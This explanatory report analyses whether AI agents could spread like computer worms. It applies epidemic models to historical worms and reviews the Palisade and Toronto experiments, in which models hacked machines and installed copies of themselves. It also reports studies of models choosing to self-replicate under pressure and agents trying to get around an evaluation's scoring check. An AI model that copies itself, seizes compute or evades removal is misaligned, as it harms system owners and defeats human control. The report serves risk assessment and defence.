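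Working together took a lot of effort. Agents posted about 37,000 messages with information or ideas and 19,000 with questions or requests, but fewer than 7,000 with results. One agent, which complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts", began assigning work and sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents still repeated each other's work. Two of them separately invented personal mailboxes, and the main message board was created five hours after other agents had set up a different one. Agents also overwrote each other's files. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

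Running many agents at once also strains shared equipment. During the earlier run, the agents used the package system so heavily that it failed on 4 July, which led OpenAI to investigate and take it offline. At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large fraction of the agents stopped simultaneously. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. The most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning, and activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

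Returns to scale can't be calculated from this evidence, because there was only one attack, the budgets varied, and the agents came and went. About 95% of the agents were instances of a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, so other models might cooperate less. The agents also weren't trying to capture as many machines as possible, so the size of the break-in is a poor measure of what 700 attackers could do.

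Wijk and colleagues relied on AI agents to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They found errors in this analysis and warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. The counts of agents and messages are more trustworthy than any judgement about how well the group worked.

Sharing can make correlated failure worse. In one case, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the answer through the intended vulnerability. Agents passed this belief on to newcomers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. An agent could have passed by submitting the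 answer it had calculated.

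## Does variety among targets stop an attack from spreading?

A worm that carries a single exploit runs out of targets once it has captured every machine with the matching flaw. If the world's computers ran widely varied software, the worm would run out sooner. An AI system that adapts its method to each machine might escape this limit, but it would have to spend longer on each one.

### The growth of a worm

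Security researchers borrowed their standard model of worms from the study of epidemics. Let N be the number of infected machines and K the number the worm is able to infect. Let β be the number of machines that each infected machine captures per hour at the very start, when almost every target is still free. Then

dN/dt = βN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the number of new infections per hour. If every target the worm found were uninfected, N infected machines would infect βN more per hour. But a fraction N/K of the targets are already infected, so only a fraction 1 − N/K of the targets the worm finds can be newly infected.

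While N is small, 1 − N/K is close to 1 and N grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/β hours. The worm spreads fastest when it has infected half its targets, at βK/4 new machines per hour. After that, most of the machines it reaches are already infected, so N levels off at K.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted this curve to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, and found that β was about 1.8 per hour. At that rate, if K is 360,000, a worm that starts on one machine needs about seven hours to infect half its targets. Defenders who notice it when it has infected 10% of them have only 2.4 hours before it reaches 90%.

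The time to reach the halfway point is roughly ln(K)/β. A tenfold increase in K adds only 2.3/β hours to that time, or 77 minutes for Code Red, while a tenfold fall in β makes the time ten times as long.

The model assumes that the copies choose their targets independently. Copies of an earlier version of Code Red didn't, because a programming mistake made every infected machine work through the same lists of addresses. Staniford and colleagues report that this version spread only linearly and never infected many machines.

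### The reproduction number

The basic model also assumes that nobody cleans up an infected machine. If owners do so after D hours on average, and the machine can then be infected again, the equation becomes

dN/dt = βN(1 − N/K) − N/D

The reproduction number is the average number of other machines that one infected machine captures before somebody cleans it up. At the start it is βD. Code Red would have had a reproduction number of 18 if each infected machine had run for ten hours. As free targets become scarce, the number falls to βD(1 − N/K), and growth stops when it reaches 1. A worm that starts with a reproduction number of 2 therefore levels off at half its targets, and one that starts with 20 levels off at 95% of them. If the number starts below 1, the worm dies out however many machines are vulnerable.

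### Five outbreaks

Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, report that the corrected version of Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. They detected it by watching blocks of unused internet addresses, which receive little traffic except from programs searching at random. The infection rate peaked at just over 2,000 machines a minute, not far below the 2,700 the model predicts. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) shows that growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30 UTC and was already slowing when a date check in the worm's code stopped it at midnight.

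β is a poor guide to how many targets remain. When Code Red started again on 1 August, its β was only 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred from this that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers. But Moore and colleagues counted 275,000 infected addresses on the first day of the second outbreak, more than three quarters as many as in the first outbreak.

Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds, compared with about every 33 minutes for Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within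 ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. After about three minutes, the copies were competing for the same network capacity, so each new copy added less than the one before. Network operators began blocking Slammer within an hour, but by then it had almost no targets left.

Conficker, a Windows worm, appeared on 21 November 2008. CAIDA's *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* shows the number of addresses searching for new targets rising in an S-curve and levelling off after about 16 hours, at roughly 115,000 per hour. Five weeks later its makers released a version that could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, which gave it more machines to infect. The Register (2009) reported that the security company F-Secure estimated 2.4 million infected machines on 13 January, 9 million on the 16th and 10 million on the 23rd.

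An industry working group then blocked most of the web domains through which Conficker's makers sent instructions. This took away their control of the infected machines but did not remove the worm. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. A worm can lose its value to the attacker long before a low reproduction number makes it die out.

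Mirai (2016) got into cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reports an initial doubling time of about 75 minutes and 64,500 infected devices after 20 hours. In September the number of infected devices stayed between 200,000 and 300,000. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the device could be infected again. The model therefore predicts a steady population once each infected device infects, on average, one other before it restarts. In November a new exploit for routers raised the total to 600,000. Router patches and action by a few large network operators then helped bring it down to about 100,000 by the end of February.

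WannaCry checked whether a particular web domain existed and stopped if it did. Researchers at the security company Kryptos Logic registered the domain about seven hours into the attack in May 2017, which cut β almost to zero without repairing any machines. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then, and that it reached another two to three million afterwards without harming them. Health Data Management's *WannaCry infected more systems globally than initially reported* says the company later told US lawmakers that the infections it had blocked could have affected 10 to 15 million systems. If that is roughly right, WannaCry was stopped before it had disrupted most of the systems it could have, though these counts don't give its growth rate.

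Of the five, only Slammer clearly stopped growing because it ran out of targets, and Code Red had nearly done so.

The final counts are less certain than the growth curves, because researchers usually count internet addresses. A home computer may get a new address each time it connects, and a whole office may share one. In two weeks of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten minutes. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Conficker* (Shin, Gu and colleagues, 2011) cites reports of 7 million to 15 million infected machines. The research institute SRI International put Conficker's active population at under 1 million for the first version and under 3 million for the second. Counts of WannaCry's victims range from 160,000 addresses in the first four days, in Bitsight's *How the Impact of WannaCry Ransomware Was Felt Around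 the World*, to the 727,000 that SecurityWeek reported.

### The monoculture argument

In 2003 Dan Geer and several other security experts warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a "software monoculture". They argued that worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was very likely to run the same software. Healey (2021), in *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace*, quotes Geer's later and stronger claim that "only monocultures enable Internet-scale failure".

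In the growth model, shared software makes K large. It also raises β for any worm that picks addresses at random. If each infected machine tries s addresses per hour, out of A addresses in total, then

β = sK/A

For Slammer, s was about 4,000 per second, K about 75,000 and A about 4.3 billion. The formula gives one capture every 14 seconds, close to the 12 seconds implied by the worm's doubling time. For Code Red it gives 3.3 captures per hour, nearly twice the fitted value, so the formula is only a rough guide.

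Variety therefore reduces both the number of vulnerable machines (K) and the number that each infected machine captures per hour early in the attack (β). Suppose Code Red's targets had been divided evenly among 20 different web server programs, only one of which had the flaw. K would have fallen from 360,000 to 18,000 and β from 1.8 to 0.09. If each machine had stayed infected for ten hours, it would have captured 0.9 others on average, so the worm would have died out.

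The same remedy would have done much less against Slammer, whose β was nearly 300 per hour. If only a hundredth of its targets had been vulnerable, each infected machine would still have infected about three others in the first hour. In their Slammer study, Moore and colleagues concluded that attackers had previously had little reason to release a random-searching worm against 20,000 machines or fewer, but that one as fast as Slammer could infect that many in under an hour.

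Healey also cites simulations in which cascading failures became far more likely once 43% of machines shared an exploitable flaw. That figure can't be a general threshold, because a fast enough worm can spread widely even if only a small population of machines shares the flaw it exploits. The Slammer worm spread around the world although it infected machines at only about one in 57,000 internet addresses, and the traffic it generated caused flight cancellations and disabled cash machines.

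Different kinds of hardware can share the same weakness. Mirai infected products from dozens of manufacturers because many of them had shipped devices with easily guessed passwords.

### An attacker that adapts

An adaptive attacker looks for whatever weakness each machine has, which raises K. But investigating a machine takes longer than sending it a ready-made exploit, which lowers β. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* tested an adaptive worm on a deliberately mixed network.

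The loss of speed could be large or small, depending on which earlier worm is used for comparison. Suppose an AI worm spends eight minutes on each target, as in the earlier example, and succeeds one time in four. If every captured machine can run the model, each one captures about 1.9 others per hour. That is slightly faster than Code Red and roughly 150 times slower than Slammer.

The following table compares a worm that has a fixed exploit with an adaptive worm that can infect ten times as many machines but is a hundred times slower. Both start on one machine, and nobody cleans up infected machines.

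| | Fixed worm | Adaptive worm |
|---|---|---|
| Machines it can infect (K) | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Captures per machine per hour at the start (β) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Doubling time at the start | 42 minutes | 69 hours |
| Time to infect half its targets | 11.5 hours | 58 days |
| Fastest growth | 25,000 per hour | 2,500 per hour |
| Infected after 1 day | about 100,000 | 1 |
| Infected after 30 days | 100,000 | about 1,300 |
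| Infected after 60 days | 100,000 | about 642,000 |

The adaptive worm overtakes the fixed one after 48 days. Starting it on 1,000 machines instead of one cuts this to 20 days, because most of the delay comes from the early doublings.

Cleaning up infected machines changes the comparison much more. The adaptive worm needs 100 hours to capture one machine, so it dies out if owners clean up in less than 100 hours on average. The fixed worm would survive even if they took only two hours. If they take 200 hours and leave the machines vulnerable, the adaptive worm levels off at 500,000 machines and the fixed one at 99,500. The two worms level off at the same size if owners take 111 hours. How long machines stay infected therefore mostly determines whether the adaptive worm's extra reach is worth its loss of speed.

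An attacker may not have to choose between ready-made exploits and adaptation, because a worm could use a ready-made exploit wherever one works and adapt only when it doesn't. It would keep the high β on common machines and slowly add the unusual ones. Conficker's makers did something similar by hand when they gave it new ways to spread.

### Easy targets fall first

The model treats all vulnerable machines as equally easy to capture. In practice, some have weaker passwords, older software or fewer defences, and the attacker captures these first even without knowing which they are. The remaining machines are harder to capture on average, so the success rate per attempt declines.

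Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a day on every machine it has not yet captured. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success on 10,000 of the machines, a 5% chance on another 30,000 and a 0.5% chance on the remaining 60,000.

| Day | Captured before that day | Success per attempt that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.8% |
| 6 | about 18,000 | 2.0% |
| 21 | about 35,000 | 1.2% |
| 101 | about 63,500 | 0.5% |

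About 36,500 machines survive the first 100 days, whereas projecting the first day's success rate forward would give fewer than 100.

The size of the drop depends on how varied the machines are. If m is the average chance of success among the machines still standing, and V is the variance of those chances, the average falls by V/(1 − m) after each round. When all the machines are equally difficult, V is zero and the success rate doesn't fall. Variety therefore slows an attack even if every machine is vulnerable to something. It also makes an early success rate a poor predictor of how far an adaptive attacker will get.

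Mirai's early growth fits this pattern but doesn't prove it. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes. With a doubling time of 75 minutes, it should have passed 64,500 about three hours later, but it took most of a day. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that slow connections or a bottleneck in the attackers' servers may have held Mirai back. Either could explain the delay even if all the devices were equally hard to infect.

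The decline isn't permanent either. A more capable model or a new exploit can raise the chance of success against the remaining machines, as the router exploit did for Mirai in November.

### Varied machines that fall together

The best objection to relying on variety is that otherwise different machines may depend on the same service. A company can run three operating systems and still have its employees log in to all of them through one identity system. Whoever controls that system can enter every machine as a legitimate user, without needing an exploit.

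Suppose a company has 1,000 machines, 100 of each of ten types, and an attacker can break into only one type. Counting only that type, K is 100. But if each of those 100 machines has an independent 1% chance of holding an administrator's login for the shared system, an attacker who captures them all has a 63% chance of getting at least one login, which gives control of the other 900 machines. The average number captured rises from 100 to about 670. A cloud provider that runs many companies' machines creates the same risk on a larger scale.

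Healey describes two such failures at software suppliers. In the SolarWinds attack, Russian intruders used one supplier to reach 18,000 companies. The flaw in log4j, a component built into many otherwise unrelated products, affected hundreds of millions of devices. Those devices varied widely in brand and operating system, but they all shared a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

However, an attacker who reaches machines through their supplier doesn't necessarily use them all. The SolarWinds intruders actively broke into about 110 of the 18,000 companies exposed, or 0.6%. The work each break-in took may have limited them, but they were also spies with good reason to stay unnoticed, so the figure doesn't show how many companies they could have broken into. A worm that tried to use all 18,000 openings would have faced different constraints.

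Shared systems also help defenders, because one organisation can repair many machines at once. The routers that Mirai captured in November 2016 were concentrated among a few European internet providers, and prompt patching had removed most of them from the botnet by 10 December. The older infections, spread over many brands of device in South America and South-East Asia, lasted longer. Antonakakis and colleagues argue that the variety of devices, countries and legal systems made a coordinated repair difficult.

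## Have AI systems spread from machine to machine by hacking?

AI systems have done this in laboratories. In May and June 2026, two groups published experiments in which an AI system broke into a computer and set up a working copy of itself there, which then broke into another computer. Both groups had planted the flaws that the AI systems used. When the first results came out, Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said that "no one has done this in the wild, as far as I know" with a model running locally, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

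In July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running for an evaluation attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had started all of them itself, so the attack isn't an example of AI systems multiplying by hacking.

### Earlier tests of self-replication

An AI system that spreads by hacking has to break into a machine and then get a copy of itself running there. Researchers first tested the copying without the break-in. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University announced that two open-weight models could make running copies of themselves, Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The models only had to start the copy on a separate file system. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of this work, noted gaps in the team's statistics.

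*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reviews the tests that followed. In 2025 Pan and colleagues at Fudan found that the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time when they gave it direct access to the target machine. RepliBench, a set of tests by Black and colleagues, split self-replication into parts, such as obtaining computing power and copying out a model's weights (its parameters). In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, but it never had to do all the parts in a row. The UK AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

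Unlike these tests of ability, a study by Zhang and colleagues looked at willingness. It found that over half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure in their work and had access to a computer cluster.

### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested hacking and copying together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each target was a server running a small website that the researchers had written with one easily exploited flaw. They told an agent where the target was and instructed it to break in and set up a working model there. They counted an attempt as successful if the new model answered requests, whether or not it went on to attack anything.

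The open-weight models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models have no access to theirs, so Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead. The 81% success rate that Palisade reports for Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which Claude installed Qwen.

The table gives the results against the first target.

| Model | Attempts | Took control of the target | Left a working model there | Refusals (not counted as attempts) |
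|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) | 4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 45 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 | 77 | 0 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 34 | 12 (33%) | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) | 77 |
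| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) | 11 |

The rise from 6% to 81% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 took nine months. Over that time, Claude models became much better at moving a very large model to another machine and getting it to run once they had broken in. Opus 4 had already taken control of the target in all 36 attempts, so the target was too easy to show whether later models had become better at breaking in.

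Refusals matter most for GPT-5.4, which declined the task in 46 of 82 runs. If those refusals count as failures, its success rate falls from 33% to 15%. Refusals are less of an obstacle with open-weight models because, as Palisade points out, further training can remove the refusals.

Palisade also says that Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single GPU, already matches GPT-5.4. Both succeeded a third of the time, but GPT-5.4 did everything in one session, while the Qwen models handed the installation to a second agent. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target 30 times, and the second agent started in only 15 of those. The samples are also small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%.

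### Copies of copies

A worm's copies must be able to make further copies. Palisade tested whether Qwen3.5-122B could do this. In the first round, the model installed itself on another machine in 9 of 47 attempts (19%). Palisade then saved the state of one such machine and launched 114 new attempts from it, against a target with a different flaw, and 10 succeeded (9%). From the machines captured in that second round, 6 of 94 attempts succeeded (6%).

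The copies took control of the target in 94% of attempts in the second round and 96% in the third, up from 64% in the first. But the share of controlled machines that ended up with a working model fell from 30% in the first round to 9% in the second and 7% in the third. According to Palisade, installations typically failed because a file transfer timed out or because the agent ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Better software might fix both problems, but Palisade didn't test that. The targets also changed from round to round, so it's unclear from the results whether the success rate would keep falling in later rounds.

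Whether a worm keeps spreading at these rates depends on how many attempts each copy gets. At the third-round rate, a copy needs about 16 attempts on average to produce one more copy. Palisade reports that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt, successful or not, takes 45 minutes, 16 attempts take 12 hours. The reproduction number would then be below 1 if defenders removed copies in less than 12 hours on average.

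In the experiment's most striking run, Palisade started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single instruction. The model captured a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy captured a machine in Finland, and the next captured one in India. Each target had a different security flaw, and nobody intervened. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. Palisade then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

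This run shows that a copy can carry on the attack without help, but one successful demonstration is little evidence of how often a copy would. The number of copies rose by one every 54 minutes rather than growing exponentially, because each copy attacked only one machine, which the researchers had prepared for it. For the number to double in that time, every copy would have had to find and capture a new target.

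### 13,000 copies in 12 hours

Palisade's public simulator shows what would happen if every copy kept attacking. It uses the measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that Opus produces 13,000 copies within 12 hours in this scenario. If it starts from one copy, the number of copies doubles about every 53 minutes.

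A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. Suppose each copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time. The number of copies then grows by a factor of 1.81 in each round, and 12 hours contain 16 rounds:

1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,300

This calculation assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus, but in the experiment Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts. The next table shows the same calculation for other attackers, still with unlimited targets and 45-minute rounds, and with nobody removing copies.

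| Attacker | Success per attempt | Copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, if it could copy itself | 81% | about 13,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, copying itself | 33% | about 100 |
| Opus 4.6, installing copies of Qwen3.5-122B that also attack | 81% for Opus, 19% for the copies | about 65 |
| Qwen3.5-122B at its third-round rate | 6% | about 3 |

The third row is closest to what Palisade had Opus do, and its result is about 1/200 of the simulator's figure. Small differences in the success rate lead to enormous differences in the result after 16 rounds, so a forecast like this is accurate only if it correctly estimates how well the later copies perform.

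The assumption of unlimited targets would fail soon afterwards. Another 12 hours at the simulator's rate would produce about 170 million copies, each on a server with a powerful GPU. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* estimates that Nvidia shipped only 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years. The Decoder reports that Palisade calls the 13,000 copies an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

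### The Toronto worm

In June a team led from the University of Toronto reported a more varied test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows computers and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. Each machine had at least one planted flaw, generally of a kind common in real companies. The worm started on one machine with no information about the others. It used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The researchers ran the test 15 times, for seven days each time, without intervening.

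On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 machines and had copies running on 20.4. The longest chain of copies, each made by the one before, had seven generations. The researchers also inspected the machines directly, because the worm could change its own software and make its logs unreliable.

The paper reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified. Dividing by all 33 machines gives 70%. The share of machines that carried copies, 61.8%, is correctly based on all 33.

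The success rate for individual attempts also depends on how it is averaged. The researchers report 44%, which gives each machine equal weight. Across all 15 runs, 337 of 996 attempts succeeded, or 34%. This second figure is lower because the worm kept returning to machines it had failed to capture. The 34% figure is more useful for predicting growth because it measures how much of the worm's effort succeeded.

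Some machines were much easier to hack than others. One was hacked in all 15 attempts, while two others were hacked only once each, in 49 and 54 attempts. The earlier example of mixed targets showed the same pattern. Retrying still helped, because different copies tried different approaches to the same machine.

When the worm correctly identified a vulnerability but failed to exploit it, faulty code was the cause about two thirds of the time. In those cases, the model had chosen a suitable approach but made mistakes such as syntax errors. The researchers expect stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes.

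Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It could look up published information about vulnerabilities as it ran, and a single document with public instructions was enough for two of the three machines. The result shows that a small model can follow new instructions quickly, but not that it can discover new flaws.

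Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time, far more often than Palisade's Qwen models did. Much of the difference is probably due to tools the Toronto researchers wrote to do the routine parts of installing the worm's software, after their model kept making mistakes when it tried to install it unaided. Most of the copies were also much smaller than Palisade's, because only machines with GPUs were meant to run the language model. The others sent their queries to a machine that had it.

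### The growth curve

On average, the number of copies of the Toronto worm rose in a roughly straight line at first and then levelled off, rather than following the S-curve of the standard growth model. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, a rate of about 3.3 machines a day. If that halfway point refers to running copies, the rate dropped to about 2 a day over the last two days.

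A straight line means that extra copies added little speed. A single copy at the start captured machines about as fast as ten copies did a few days later. The number of attempts is consistent with this. The worm made about 66 attempts per run, so if ten copies were running on average, each made only about one attempt a day. The researchers say that a single target required hundreds of calls to the model.

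They attribute the later slowdown to the size of the network and the difficulty of the remaining machines. Difficult machines may also have slowed the early growth, since the easiest were hacked first and each new copy faced harder targets than its parent had. The model may also have been a bottleneck. Each run could make about ten requests to it at once, so if every copy made one request at a time, copies would have had to wait once there were more than ten.

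Averaging could hide faster growth in individual runs, because if the 15 runs speed up on different days, their average rises more steadily than any one of them. A network of 33 machines also allows only five doublings, and a shortage of targets slows the last of those. The curve is therefore evidence against rapid compounding at this scale, but it can't show how the same worm would grow among thousands of machines.

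In one run, which the researchers left out of their averages, they had accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing administrator passwords for the whole test network. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and set off a second wave.

The accident supports the earlier point about varied machines that depend on a shared login. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026), which covers Palisade's study, warns that shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere, and the accident supports this too.

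### Whose computing power?

In the 15 main runs, the Toronto researchers' worm ran on 30 GPUs that the researchers provided and all the runs shared, although they describe it as running on stolen computing power. Five of the 33 machines stood in for computers with GPUs. When the worm captured one of them, it started another copy there but gained no processing power. The main runs therefore tested whether copies lead to more copies, but not the part of the feedback claim in which the worm uses captured computing power for further attacks. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with only one GPU might have spread more slowly.

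They tested this part separately, on the same five machines with real GPUs attached. An agent that already had full control of the machine had to install the language model and start a copy of itself that used that model. This worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). On the same machines, the agent started an ordinary copy, which relied on a model elsewhere, in 30 of 32 attempts.

The two tests allow a rough estimate of how often an attack on a GPU machine would have added computing power. In the main runs, 56 of the worm's 108 attempts to take control of the five GPU machines succeeded. If 68.8% of those captures had led to a working model, about 36% of attempts would have given the worm another GPU to run on. That rate could sustain growth for as long as the worm kept finding GPU machines. They made up 15% of this network and are scarcer among the computers most attackers can reach.

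Palisade's copies ran on the captured machines' own GPUs, unlike those in the Toronto runs. But every machine that Palisade's agents attacked had suitable GPUs, so the agents didn't have to look for them. Palisade expects that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding servers with suitable GPUs that are reachable and weak enough to break into. Neither experiment showed a system searching a varied network for GPUs and then using the ones it captured to speed up the attack.

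### No defenders

The machines in both experiments had no antivirus software or intrusion detection, and nobody defended them or cleaned them up while the worm was spreading. The Toronto worm had to find its own targets, but every machine on its network was vulnerable and could reach every other.

A few secure machines would have made little difference, but a network of mostly secure machines would have slowed the worm greatly. Suppose that only one machine in ten has a usable flaw, and that the worm can't tell which. If attempts on secure machines take as long as attempts on flawed ones, the overall success rate falls from 34% to 3.4%, and an average capture takes 29 attempts instead of three. A copy that makes one attempt a day would need about a month to produce another, and even slow defenders would probably find it before then.

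Other features of the tests may have made the worms look weaker than real ones would be. The Toronto researchers deliberately left out anything that would help their worm hide, and Palisade didn't train a model for the task or tune its software to a particular model. The Toronto worm also used a small model from 2025. A determined attacker could improve on all of this, so the measured rates aren't upper limits for AI worms.

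O'Reilly told The Guardian that such tests often take place in environments "like soft jelly", and that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. He also thought that the size of the models would expose an attacker. Futurism quotes him as saying that a skilled intruder who sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every machine captured would be like someone swinging a ball and chain in a china shop. The size objection is strong against Palisade's design, in which each copy of Qwen3.5-122B was about 119 gigabytes, but weaker against the Toronto design, which needs the full model only on machines with GPUs.

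Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, said that before long nobody would be able to stop a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His own experiment falls far short of that. The copies with the best chance of spreading were small open-weight models, and the researchers had chosen every target. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar kinds of attack. Page (2026), in *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, found outside experts similarly divided over how much alarm the Toronto worm justifies.

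The nearest thing to independent confirmation is a set of recent experiments by Xudong Pan at Fudan. *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that in several of these, models given a little prompting hacked into remote systems and chose to copy themselves there to gain resources. In one study, 11 of 32 models replicated when given instructions such as "prevent yourself from being killed". These results suggest that the ability isn't limited to the models and software that Palisade used, but the number of models that can replicate doesn't show how fast the copies would multiply.

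Palisade has published its code and experiment records, so other groups can check its results directly. The Toronto team is restricting access to its worm, but is working on a way for vetted researchers to request it. The team plans to release the test network, which would let other researchers add defences and repeat the measurements.

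## How much useful computing power can hacked machines supply?

A worm that runs on stolen computing power needs machines that can run its model, and most computers can't. A camera or printer can't hold a capable model. An ordinary office PC can run a small model, or a somewhat larger one very slowly.

### Memory and slow links

The memory a model's weights take up is simple to calculate:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

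A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory when stored in a common format that uses two bytes per parameter. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 13.5 gigabytes but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

The first two rows of the table show the hardware and rental prices from *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A100s and H100s are Nvidia data-centre GPUs, here with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The third row is a calculation for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI has never confirmed the size.

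| Model | Memory for the weights | GPUs | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54 GB at two bytes per parameter | one A100 | $1–2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | about 119 GB | two H100s | $5–8 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1,800 GB at one byte per parameter | at least 23 H100s | about $58–92 |

Speed is also a problem, because the processor has to read the weights from memory to write each token. Suppose an office PC can read 50 gigabytes a second and a data-centre GPU 2,000. The compressed 27-billion-parameter model could then write at most 4 tokens a second on the PC and about 150 on the GPU. At 4 tokens a second, the 10 million tokens that Mako used per website would take a month. The actual time would be shorter, because models read text much faster than they write it, but the PC would still be poorly suited to hacking. Some models, including Qwen3.5-122B, are faster because they use only a fraction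 of their weights for each token, but all their weights still have to be in memory.

An attacker could split a large model among many small machines, each holding a few of its layers. Every token then has to pass through all the machines in turn. If there are 20 machines and each link takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least a second, and a 1,000-token answer about 17 minutes. The machines could work on 20 answers at once to avoid sitting idle, but all 20 would stall whenever somebody switched off one of the machines. GPUs in a data centre have far faster links and are rarely switched off.

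Slow links also delay copying. Sending 119 gigabytes takes 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, but 13 hours at the 20 megabits per second that a home connection might provide. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested it.

### Reach

A hacked machine that can't run the model adds no computing power, but it may still give the attacker more targets and more ways into them. For example, a printer on an office network can connect to computers that nobody can reach from the internet, and a weak server may hold passwords for a strong one.

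*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm that runs on both machines with GPUs and weaker machines that rely on a GPU elsewhere. Copies on the weaker machines switch to another GPU if theirs is overloaded or disappears. In the Toronto tests, an A100 could handle about three requests at once, and a newer Blackwell GPU about six. If a worm held 10,000 machines and its only GPUs were A100s in 100 of them, about 300 copies could use the model at any moment. Capturing another 10,000 cameras would give the worm more places to attack from but no more capacity to run the model.

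The Toronto results also allow a rough estimate of how slowly such a worm would gain GPUs. Suppose 1% of the machines it captures have a suitable GPU, and it gets the model running on 68.8% of those, as in the separate GPU test. It would then have to capture about 145 machines to gain one working GPU, which would take about 430 attempts if 34% succeed. The worm made about 66 attempts a week while using up to ten requests at a time, or about 20 attempts a week for each A100's worth of capacity. If the model's speed limited that rate, one A100 would take about five months to gain another. A faster model would shorten this, as would a way to tell in advance which machines have GPUs.

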